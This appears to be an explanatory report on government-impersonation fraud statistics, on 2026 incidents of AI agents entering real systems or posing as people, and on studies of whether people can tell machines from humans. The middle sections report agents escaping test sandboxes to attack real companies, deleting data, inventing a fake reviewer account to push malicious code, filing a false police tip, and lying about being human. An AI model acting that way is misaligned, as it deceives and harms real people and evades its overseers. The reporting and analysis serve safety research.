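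The figure of 260 also comes from a table whose rows don't sum to the FBI's own total. The FBI gives each complaint only one crime type, so the rows should sum to the 22,364 AI-related complaints it reports overall, but they sum to 13,496, which leaves 8,868 complaints missing. If the missing complaints follow the same pattern as the others, about 430 government impersonation complaints, or 1.3% of them, mentioned AI. If every missing complaint concerned government impersonation, which is very unlikely, the share would be 28%. The FBI also reports elsewhere that 8,712 complaints mentioned both AI and cryptocurrency, but this table gives 7,623. It is safer to treat 260 as a minimum for the number of government impersonation complaints that mentioned AI.

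### Why so few complaints mention AI

One explanation is that fraudsters do not need AI. A caller can frighten someone with a threat of arrest and a faked caller ID. The FBI was already warning about fake officers in March 2022, and told the public then that no real official would ask for payment by prepaid card or at a cryptocurrency machine.

People in call centres still do much of this impersonation. In December 2025 Indian investigators, working with the FBI, broke up a network based in Noida that had defrauded more than 600 US citizens. Its callers ran technical support scams and posed as agencies such as the DEA. Victims reported losses of more than $48.7 million, nearly seven times the total for all government impersonation complaints that mentioned AI. The comparison is loose, since some of the network's money came from technical support scams and its staff may have used AI for scripts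 or translation.

The low count may instead mean that victims do not notice AI. In investment fraud, complaints mentioning AI accounted for $632 million of the more than $8 billion lost, and the FBI concludes from this that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That does not follow, because the same gap would appear if most investment fraudsters used no AI.

Victims are likely to miss the use of AI because they never see the software that wrote a caller's script and seldom know the real officer's voice. *University of Miami student targeted by sophisticated fake jury duty warrants* (Walker) quotes a student who said her caller "sounded exactly like a police officer". The caller told her not to hang up, claimed to be tracking her phone and said she faced fines of $1,000 and $15,000. She began driving to a police station and took about 30 minutes to recognise the fraud. An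 analyst reading her description in a complaint could not tell whether she had heard a confident human caller or a synthetic voice.

The uncertainty is easy to put into numbers. Let a be the share of these frauds that involve AI, and d the chance that a victim of such a fraud mentions AI in the complaint. If nobody mentions AI by mistake, then

a = 0.008 ÷ d.

Fraudsters used AI in 1.6% of cases if half of these victims mention it, 8% if one in ten does, and 80% if one in a hundred does. Tests of how well people recognize a voice clone help to estimate d, the share who mention AI, but d also depends on whether victims who suspect AI write that in their reports.

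The complaints show that government impersonation can succeed without AI, but not that fraudsters seldom use it. Investigators could learn more by examining a random sample of the voicemails that victims have saved, or by looking for voice-cloning software on seized devices, such as those Indian investigators took in the Noida raid.

The complaints also give little support to the common belief that AI caused the rise. Government Executive's *Scammers posing as federal officials drive complaints up* (2026) describes AI voice and messaging tools as fuelling a wider surge in impersonation fraud, and reports the same 260 mentions. Complaints of government impersonation rose by 15,057 in 2025. Even if none of the 260 complaints would have existed without AI, they would account for less than 2% of the increase. AI could have caused more of it only through frauds whose victims did not mention AI,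 or through complaints missing from the FBI's table.

### Why the totals cannot be added together

The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026), a notice of 17 September, reports nearly 61,000 complaints and more than $1.6 billion in losses between January 2025 and July 2026. Subtracting the annual figures for 2025 leaves about 28,600 complaints and $800 million in losses for the first seven months of 2026, assuming that the FBI used the same category both times and did not revise its earlier figures much. That is roughly 4,100 complaints a month, compared with 2,700 a month in 2025.

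K99.1FM's *Imposter scams have cost victims more than $1.5 billion since January* dated the losses "between January and July", apparently mistaking the 19-month total for the total from the first seven months of 2026. That would make the 2026 losses almost twice as large as they seem to have been.

The September notice also gives separate figures for some of the stories that callers tell. Threats over missed jury duty or court dates led to 6,833 complaints and nearly $36 million in losses, or about $5,300 each. There were only 1,809 complaints about fraudsters who posed as foreign police or diplomats to threaten foreign nationals, students and members of ethnic communities, but those victims lost more than $140 million, about $77,000 each. Some of these fraudsters wore false police uniforms and used mock-ups of government offices. The FBI said that AI also lets fraudsters appear as officials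 on video calls, but did not say how many such calls there were. The high losses may be due more to the threat than to the technology, since victims have trouble checking a threat from unknown officials overseas.

People told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that they had lost about $920 million to government impersonators in 2025, up from $789 million in 2024 (FTC, 2026). Reported losses to impostors of every kind, including those who posed as banks and other businesses, totaled $3.5 billion. Reports of government impostors rose by 40%, partly because of false messages about unpaid road tolls, according to an agency article reprinted in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026).

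| Count | Period | What it covers | Reports | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, annual report | 2025 | Government impersonation | 32,424 | $797.9 million |
| FBI, September notice | January 2025 to July 2026 | Police or government impersonation | Nearly 61,000 | More than $1.6 billion |
| FTC, government impostors | 2025 | Government impersonation, including false toll messages | Up 40% on 2024 | About $920 million |
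| FTC, all impostors | 2025 | Impersonation of government, businesses and others | More than 1 million | $3.5 billion |

Adding the two FBI totals would count 2025 twice, and adding the two FTC totals would count the government impostors twice. Adding the FBI's losses to the FTC's could also count some losses twice, because one victim may complain to both agencies, and the number who did cannot be determined from the published totals. The FBI's $797.9 million and the FTC's $920 million add up to about $1.72 billion, which is the combined loss only if no victim reported to both. If everyone who complained to the FBI also complained to the FTC, the combined loss would be $920 million.

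Some false officials probably also fall outside the FBI's government impersonation category. The FBI's annual report puts losses to recovery scams, in which someone offers to get back stolen cryptocurrency, at $1.4 billion, and notes more complaints of people posing as government officials in these scams. That is more than all the losses listed under government impersonation, so the FBI must have put much of the recovery fraud under other crime types. The $1.4 billion may also include money that victims had lost in earlier frauds.

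### Telling more fraud from more reporting

The number of complaints can rise because there are more frauds or because more victims report them. In symbols,

complaints = frauds × share of frauds that victims report.

Complaints to the FBI about government impersonation rose 87% in 2025, but part of that increase could come from victims reporting a larger share of frauds. If, for illustration, they had reported 5% of these frauds in 2024 and 7% in 2025, the number of frauds would have risen by only about a third.

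Agencies have been working to make reporting easier. According to the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026), the FTC met federal court officials in April 2026 to discuss jury scams and offered courts links for reporting them. Its fraud database, Consumer Sentinel, also gained new contributors that spring, including state courts and three sheriff's offices. These changes could raise the number of reports in 2026 without any increase in fraud. Public warnings may also raise it. The FBI (2025) warned Alaskans about false officers in December 2025, and Simple News Channel reported new warnings from the FBI's Philadelphia office and the Baltimore police in spring 2026.

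Greater use of IC3 in general does not explain the 2025 rise, because extortion complaints grew by only 3% that year and phishing and spoofing complaints fell by 1%. A change specific to government impersonation might explain it, such as more publicity or a different way of sorting complaints. FBI analysts can assign the crime type themselves, and the bureau changed its list of types in 2025.

The steady average loss is modest evidence of a real increase. If publicity had mainly prompted reports from people who hung up on a suspicious call, the average should have fallen. Something like that seems to have happened at the FTC, where reports of government impostors rose by 40% and losses by only 17%, probably because many people reported toll messages without having paid. But a few very large losses can keep an average high, so this evidence is far from conclusive.

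Losses reported to both agencies rose in 2025, which also points to more fraud. The increase was 97% in the FBI's figures and 17% in the FTC's. Both agencies collect reports from across the country, so a change in the amount of fraud cannot by itself explain the difference. The difference must also depend on who reports to each agency and how each one sorts the reports.

Local police counts provide a separate check, but the numbers are small. One county in the Tampa area received 44 reports of jury-duty scams by early August 2026, up from 25 in all of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Jury Duty Scams Mark Latest Evolution of Impersonation Fraud* (2026), which cited *The Wall Street Journal*. At that pace, the county would have about 70 by the end of the year. News coverage can raise local counts, as it can the FBI's.

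A yearly survey of randomly chosen adults would separate the two causes better. It would ask everyone the same questions, including whether a false officer had contacted them, whether they had paid and whether they had told anyone. Researchers could then estimate the share of frauds that victims report and see whether it had changed. Telephone companies' logs of calls that faked a police number would also help, because they do not depend on complaints. If those calls had also nearly doubled, more reporting would be an unlikely explanation for the rise in complaints.

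## AI agents that took false identities or entered restricted systems

People planned the frauds described above, and AI at most supplied a voice, a picture or a document. AI agents have also broken into computer systems and lied about who they were, with or without orders from a person. Most of the cases without orders come from tests that AI developers and a government institute ran in 2026. None of the agents in these cases is known to have posed as a police officer or entered a police database, though one sent the police a false witness statement.

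### Agents acting on orders

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on companies and government agencies. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded with a few. People picked the targets and made the main decisions, and Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. Claude collected usernames and passwords that gave access to further systems, although some of the credentials it reported did not work.

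An agent that logs in with a stolen password poses as the account's owner, as Singh did at the federal portal, but only to a login page. The campaign completed the first two steps of the feared case, entering a system and taking identities from it, because people wanted it to.

The security firm CrowdStrike found that four hacking groups had used Claude and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in attacks between May and August 2026, according to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

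An agent known as MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. When a developer who helped maintain the library rejected the code, the agent published an attack on his reputation to make him change his mind, according to Anthropic. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that a human was at least partly behind the attack, but it is hard to say whose idea it was. Readers could not tell from the attack alone how much of it the agent's operator had asked for.

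### Break-ins without orders

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that the agents were supposed to have no internet access but found a way online and concluded that Hugging Face would have the solution to their test. About 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages in a week, and around 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Hugging Face took days to detect the intrusion, and OpenAI took longer to realise its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face investigated without knowing whether the intruder was a person or a program.

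The attack led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had attacked real systems, as Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July. A later search found a fourth. In all four, Claude's task was to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

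Two of these incidents gave an agent material that an impostor could use. Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to selected cybersecurity users, uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database. Another model, Opus 4.7, mistook a real company for the fictional one because their names were similar. It downloaded the company's user data in bulk and deleted records.

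Neither model is known to have used these credentials or records to pose as someone in a conversation. Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* likewise found no obvious attempt to con people in the break-ins that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed by early August. The malicious package deceived anyone who took it for ordinary software, but this did not involve impersonation.

The three incidents in Anthropic's first search involved six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. This is a poor estimate of how often Claude would break into a real system if it could. Many of the runs may never have offered a chance to do so, and the search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. It found nothing else as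 serious, although this result depends on Claude recognising misconduct by other copies of Claude.

Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised it. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realised that its surroundings were real, but it carried on in most reruns, so it may have stopped only by chance.

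### The invented software users

The clearest case of an agent inventing identities without orders comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to break into a simulated company network and complete a task such as finding a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do.

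In 10 of the runs, an agent acted on the live internet against real people or organisations, which the exercise did not call for. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

That agent had searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found two software developers who had nothing to do with it, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The name of one project matched a word from the exercise, and one developer's email domain matched a record on the agent's machine. The agent wrongly concluded from these coincidences that malicious code in a developer's program would eventually reach a computer inside the simulated network.

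The program was open-source, so anyone could read its code and propose a change, but a maintainer had to approve the change. The agent opened an account on GitHub, the website that hosts the project, and submitted a change containing malicious code. It also emailed the maintainers, posing as a human user of the program. When a bystander warned that the code was malicious, the agent said it had left the code in by accident after private testing.

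The agent then created a second account, whose supposed owner claimed to have reviewed the change and found nothing wrong. The agent used the first account to thank the second for its independent check. The effort lasted about 34 hours. According to The Decoder, the agent switched to Danish at one point to deceive a Danish-speaking maintainer.

The bystander was Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, he told Reuters that he had not realised he was arguing with an AI agent, and that the two accounts' replies made him doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer refused the change.

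A second opinion is useful only if it is independent. Suppose an honest reviewer approves nine in ten good changes and one in ten malicious ones. By the earlier rule for updating odds, the reviewer's approval multiplies the odds that a change is good by nine. But if every contributor, honest or not, can invent a reviewer who always approves, the approval leaves the odds unchanged. Demir's test of the code worked because it did not depend on who owned either account.

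Gökmen (2026) reported in *AI models used fake identities to target real people during testing* that AISI said it had never before seen an agent deceive a real person this seriously without prompting. AISI's investigation found no evidence of real-world harm, but AISI warned that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

### Comparing the models

The 17 actions by Mythos 5 and the 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol are counts and not rates, as The Hacker News points out. The number of runs gives a rough rate. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs, a figure that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of its 35:

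Mythos 5: 9 ÷ 43 ≈ 21%

GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 ÷ 35 ≈ 3%.

The other five models took no such actions in 44 combined runs. If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to this behaviour and every run were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

However, the runs were not independent, so one agent's misconduct could have led to another's. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI also has not shown that it tested the two models under the same conditions. Mythos 5 may well be more prone to misconduct, but these runs cannot show by how much.

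AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July and stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. The team found the transfers through general security monitoring, because nobody was watching the agents' activity as it happened. The institute has since begun adding live monitoring and now requires staff to justify internet access for each test.

Most of what is known about the incident comes from AISI and from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in how people see its model. AISI said in August that it planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and by late October it was sharing transcripts and access with METR, according to Bot Mutiny. This review is separate from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covered the Hugging Face attack, and from METR's agreement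 with Anthropic to investigate the four break-ins.

### Whether the agent thought the people were real

An agent that believes it is in a simulation may think it is deceiving no one. In August, AISI said its evidence on this was mixed and that it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

In July, Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing in its reasoning that the internet was simulated. By September, it thought it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the results the model had received during the attack, one at a time and without the surrounding task. The copies were much more likely to recognise that the results came from real systems. Having a task to finish seems to have biased how the model read the evidence.

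On 23 October, Anthropic and AISI both published further experiments on the July incident. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in the log, without real internet access, to see what it would do next. Bot Mutiny reports that the model began the attack in 83% of replays from early points. After researchers edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people, the figure fell to 13%.

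Once the attack was under way, such edits made little difference. Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of replays from the middle or late stages, and in 5% when the log was edited to show that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggested that the model had built up a kind of momentum. If so, a warning would need to come before the agent first takes a false identity, because an agent that has already told several lies will probably keep lying.

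AISI's researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would cause harm. The model attacked just as often when the summary made clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Anthropic's result, a fall from 83% to 13%, may differ because Anthropic changed the model's own reasoning, while AISI changed a description of its situation. A model may be affected more by a concern in its own reasoning than by the same fact in a summary. Nobody has yet tested the two edits side by side.

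In AISI's technical paper *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A simple mistake about its surroundings does not explain this. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

The model also often gave bad reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated, but never for thinking that they were real. AISI said this could indicate motivated reasoning, in which the wish to finish the task shapes the conclusion. But a model that has spent much of its training in simulations might expect to be in one, and would then make the same one-sided errors without any motive. AISI said it would need further experiments and information about the model's training to confirm its explanation.

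It is unclear whether the agent knew that it was deceiving a real person. It was trying to deceive either way, because the second account was useful only if the maintainer, real or simulated, believed it belonged to somebody else.

### How far the test explains the behaviour

In some runs, AISI had set the task up wrongly, which gave the agent a reason to cheat because it believed no solution existed within the rules. In the run that Anthropic examined, Mythos 5 turned to the GitHub project after permitted methods failed. AISI had also not told the agents to avoid social engineering, because it had not thought this necessary.

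Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre, thinks talk of rogue AI hides these human decisions. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Her point has some force, since human attackers routinely use social engineering, and a model asked to behave like an attacker might reasonably treat it as part of the task.

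The set-up cannot fully explain the agent's behaviour, because in some runs it went beyond the exercise even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. Asking an agent to attack a simulated network also does not give it permission to deceive a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, told Scientific American that similar conduct across several developers' models suggests the problem is hard to fix, since the companies have large financial incentives to prevent it but have not managed to.

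John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, offers an explanation that allows for both views. According to The Decoder, he thinks training can leave a model with different habits for different kinds of task. A model that recognises a hacking exercise may behave as it did in training tasks that rewarded only completion, and the honesty it learned elsewhere may not carry over. On this account, an agent that invents reviewers in a hacking exercise might behave honestly when it books a hotel.

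There is little direct evidence about how AI agents behave on ordinary errands. According to Tuquero, a man asked his AI assistant in August 2026 to book a gym class. It booked him into classes several weeks beyond what the gym allowed and removed another person from the waiting list. The assistant overstepped its instructions, but Tuquero does not describe it claiming to be anyone else. AISI studied only hacking exercises. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its four incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack.

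Anthropic found that three of its later models did better in the replays, beginning the GitHub attack in 0 to 13% of them. But these models were continuing a log that another model had written, and their outputs more often stated that they were being evaluated. AISI could not tell whether they behaved better because of improved training or because they treated the replay as a possible test. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its publicly available models, which AISI had switched off, would have flagged the GitHub attack immediately.

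### A false witness and other false forms

On 18 July 2026, a week before the AISI incident, an AI agent submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one of those pages was a police page about the murder with a tip form. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to recall someone matching the description near the street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect.

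The agent's false homicide tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reported that police found no sign of unauthorized access to their systems. The agent needed no credential to put a false statement into police records because the form was open to the public. ReportCyber was also open to the public when Australian fraudsters filed false reports there.

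Whether this was impersonation depends on how one reads the message. The police objected that the system had presented invented information as if it came from someone who knew about a homicide, which amounts to posing as a witness. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but says further analysis could change this view. The blank name and contact fields fit Anthropic's reading, because a convincing witness would probably leave contact details, though the tip would still have given any investigator who received it a false lead.

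Claude's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms. Like AISI, Anthropic had listed the dangers it expected and left out the one that occurred. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police nine days later. Until then, the police did not know that the tip in their records was a false statement from an AI system.

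In a separate test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before the final step of a government form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок*, an article on the Ukrainian news site izvestia.kiev.ua that cites Bloomberg, says these were 20 applications for US visas. The agent seems to have misunderstood the website rather than tried to pose as an applicant.

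Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes Claude reaching data that required a fee or an access token, a type of digital credential. In one case, Mythos 5 was helping a company researcher with a statistics project when it got past a restriction on a government database and obtained vote counts from Georgia without paying. According to Bot Mutiny, the data contained only totals, and Anthropic says Claude did not reach any individual voter's records. The data would not have helped anyone pose as an official or a voter.

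### Claims to be human

The best-known early example of a model lying to pass as human comes from a 2023 test of OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

The testers had asked GPT-4 to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. Those notes make this a clear case of deliberate deception. The exchange was part of an arranged test, so it shows that GPT-4 could tell such a lie but not how often it would.

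Claude made a similar claim in 2025, when Anthropic put it in charge of a small shop in the company's office. It told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that it had no body, it became confused about its identity and tried to contact the company's security staff. Claude gained nothing from the claim, which was easy to disprove, so it was more likely a mistake than a plan to deceive.

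*RealityTest* found that models also differ widely in whether they admit to being AI when asked. But even a model that always answered truthfully could have deceived Demir, because he took the two GitHub accounts for people and had no reason to ask.

### How far each agent got

The table sets the main cases against the four steps of the feared case, and adds whose idea each one was.

| Case | Whose idea? | Entered a restricted system? | Took an identity from it? | Presented a false identity to a person? | Obeyed? |
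|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | People's | Yes | Yes, usernames and passwords | No known case | Does not apply |
| Hugging Face | The agents' | Yes | No known case | No known case | Does not apply |
| Mythos 5, malicious package | The agent's | Yes, with leaked credentials | No known case | No known case | Does not apply |
| Opus 4.7, wrong company | The agent's, by mistake | Yes | It copied user data | No known case | Does not apply |
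| AISI, GitHub project | The agent's | No | No, it invented them | Yes | No |
| Philadelphia tip | The agent's | No, the form was public | No | Yes, as a witness, on a form | No |
| GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA | The agent's, in a staged test | No | No, it invented one | Yes | Yes |

None of the agents that entered restricted systems are known to have posed as someone else when dealing with a person. The agents that did pose as people used invented identities. Human impostors divided in much the same way. A user of a program is easy to invent, and the program's maintainer has no register to check. Inventing a police officer is riskier because a suspicious listener can call the police station.

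The AISI agent did try to get hold of a real identity. According to SC Media, some of its emails to the developers carried malicious downloads meant to obtain GitHub credentials, so that it could approve the change itself. If this had worked, the agent would have gained access by deceiving someone, whereas the feared machine gains access first and deceives people afterwards. Mythos 5 has carried out parts of the feared sequence in separate tests. In one, it entered a company's database with leaked credentials, and in another it posed as two software users. It is not known to have done both in a single run.

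## Experiments on whether people can tell a machine from a person

The student who challenged the malicious code on GitHub did not realise he was arguing with an AI agent. Researchers have tested how easily people make this mistake, mostly by having volunteers chat with a hidden partner or judge a recording. Far fewer have tested whether people who are fooled then comply with the machine's requests.

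### Text

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably pick the person. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports results from 1,023 games played with 126 psychology students and 158 paid online workers. Each judge chatted with the person and the machine side by side for up to five minutes.

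Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human in 73% of games when the researchers had told it to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. When the researchers told it to convince the judge that it was human but gave it no persona, the rate was 36%. Removing the persona lowered the rate for Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B from 56% to 38%. Judges chose ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23% of games, and some of them explained that an AI would not be so rude.

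Judges who could not tell GPT-4.5 from a person would pick it as the human about half the time. They picked it 73% of the time, so they were detecting a real difference but drawing the wrong conclusion from it, because GPT-4.5 fitted their idea of a human better than the human did.

Judges still could not reliably tell the machine from the person when they had more time. In a second experiment with 396 games, every conversation lasted 15 minutes and contained nearly three times as many messages. Judges chose GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, as the human in 59% of its games and LLaMa in 56%.

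The persona matters a great deal, but a fraudster can supply one. Jones said in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* that it was "relatively easy" to prompt the models to be indistinguishable from people. A newer model may not need a human to write the persona. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the game that human players received and had it write its own instructions. They expected it to fail because the test was in Finnish, which has much less training data than English.

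The Finnish judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. Segersven and Henttonen scored them with

(right − wrong) ÷ all games = (17 − 16) ÷ 36 ≈ 0.03,

where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With so few games, the judges' true score could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.30 to 0.36. They may have had a modest ability that the test was too small to detect.

Judges in both experiments often relied on poor clues. Finnish judges who relied on wording were wrong more often than right, with a score of −0.35, largely because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Questions about memories, feelings and tastes worked slightly better than chance. In the American games, judges made small talk 61% of the time, but they were most accurate when they typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges tried either tactic, and those who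 did may have been better at the game.

Nobody played a police officer in these games. If people treat slang and typing errors as signs of a human, writing in the formal style of a police force might make both machines and real officers seem more like machines. Even a recipient who feels sure that a human wrote the message still has to decide whether that person is from the police.

### Imitating one particular person

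It is harder for a machine to pose as a named officer to that officer's colleagues than to pose as a stranger. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system to imitate one of the researchers, using ten years of that researcher's private messages. The judges were 20 of the researcher's friends and colleagues.

In 20 rounds against the researcher it was imitating, the system fooled the judge 7 times. In another 10 rounds, against a friend who was also imitating the researcher, judges preferred the system 7 times. Neither result differs reliably from chance. The rules favoured the impostor, since players had to discuss a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and could not ask personal questions, which a suspicious colleague would probably ask first.

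Wellyanto and colleagues describe a separate experiment, the Individual Turing Test, in which imitations based on a volunteer's messages failed to fool acquaintances but were far more convincing to strangers. This difference helps police impersonators, who usually approach people who have never met the real officer.

### Why raw accuracy misleads

In most voice and video tests, people judge one item at a time, and the percentage they get right can be misleading. A listener who calls every recording fake will catch every fake without having any ability to tell them apart. Researchers therefore use two figures. The hit rate is the share of fakes that a listener calls fake, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine items that the listener calls fake. The sensitivity index d' (pronounced "d prime") combines them:

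d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms).

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve. It is 0 at 50%, positive above that and negative below. A d' of 0 means the listener cannot tell fake from genuine.

Suppose a listener has 70% hits and 40% false alarms. Then

d' = 0.524 − (−0.253) ≈ 0.78.

A more suspicious listener with 90% hits and 69% false alarms has a d' of about 0.79. This listener catches many more fakes but is hardly any better at telling them from real recordings. In a test with equal numbers of each, the first listener would get 65% right and the second 60.5%.

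Accuracy also depends on how common fakes are. Someone who believes every caller is genuine scores 50% if half the calls are fake and 99% if one in a hundred is, even though d' is zero in both cases.

### Cloned voices

A voice clone can deceive people about who is speaking or whether a person is speaking at all. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested each kind of deception on a different group. They cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with a commercial tool from ElevenLabs.

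The 304 listeners in the first group heard pairs of clips and said whether both came from the same person. The researchers did not mention AI. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener answered "same" 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two real speakers with similar voices, so listeners were not simply answering "same" every time.

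The 300 listeners in the second group heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones. Their false alarm rate was therefore 32.6%, which gives a d' of about 0.73, close to the invented listener's.

The first result matters for people who know the real voice, such as Susie Wiles's acquaintances. Only the second result applies to a householder who has never heard the real deputy, so the impostor could use a synthetic voice that doesn't copy a real person's.

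Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, compared clones with generic synthetic voices. They ran three online experiments, each with 50 listeners in the UK, using single sentences from 40 human speakers and matching synthetic voices. The table shows their results beside those from the American speakers.

| Test | Fakes called fake | Real voices called fake | d' |
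|---|---|---|---|
| American speakers, clones | 61% | 33% | 0.73 |
| UK listeners, clones | 42% | 38% | 0.10 |
| UK listeners, clones mixed with generic voices | 30% | 28% | 0.13 |
| UK listeners, generic voices | 59% | 19% | 1.30 |

The UK listeners could barely tell cloned voices from real ones, but they were noticeably better at telling generic voices from real ones. A clone is therefore useful to an impostor even if the victim does not know the real officer, because copying any real person makes the voice sound more human.

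How the recordings were prepared may explain why the UK listeners did so much worse with clones than the listeners who heard the American speakers. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and background noise from every recording, real or synthetic, and used only sentences the speakers had read aloud. Barrington and colleagues included unscripted speech and found that people judged unscripted and longer clips more accurately. A fraudster can choose a short, clean recording for a voicemail but will find it harder to keep a live call short and scripted.

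Listeners in the UK also rated how dominant and trustworthy the voices sounded, before learning that some were synthetic. On a scale from 0 to 100, generic synthetic voices averaged 58 for dominance and human voices averaged 40. In the experiment with cloned voices, the clones averaged 49 and the human voices 44. Generic voices also seemed slightly more trustworthy than human ones. A commanding voice would suit someone posing as a police officer, but these recordings were of a passage about rainbows and contained no orders.

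### Spoken conversation

Holding a conversation is harder for software than reading a sentence aloud. For *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues recorded 28 volunteers talking with nine AI voice systems, usually for 20 to 60 seconds. They then had 397 people listen to dialogues and say whether the second speaker was human or a machine.

All nine systems failed to pass as human, with judges taking them for people in 7% to 31% of trials, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for those speaking Chinese. The systems' replies made sense, but their speech was too regular in rhythm, and they seldom hesitated, breathed audibly or said "um". Dialogues that the researchers scripted and converted to speech fooled people more often than most of the live systems did.

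People might have detected the systems sooner on a real call, because Li and colleagues discarded dialogues in which a system admitted to being AI and evened out the pauses, which would have hidden slow replies. On the other hand, their judges were listening for a machine. The researchers finished collecting judgements in September 2025, and the systems included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which later models have replaced, so the finding that the systems failed may already be out of date.

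An impostor can operate without having software hold a live conversation. The caller who posed as Captain Moser left a voicemail, and a fraudster who uses a voice clone in real time does the talking himself, so the hesitations are his own.

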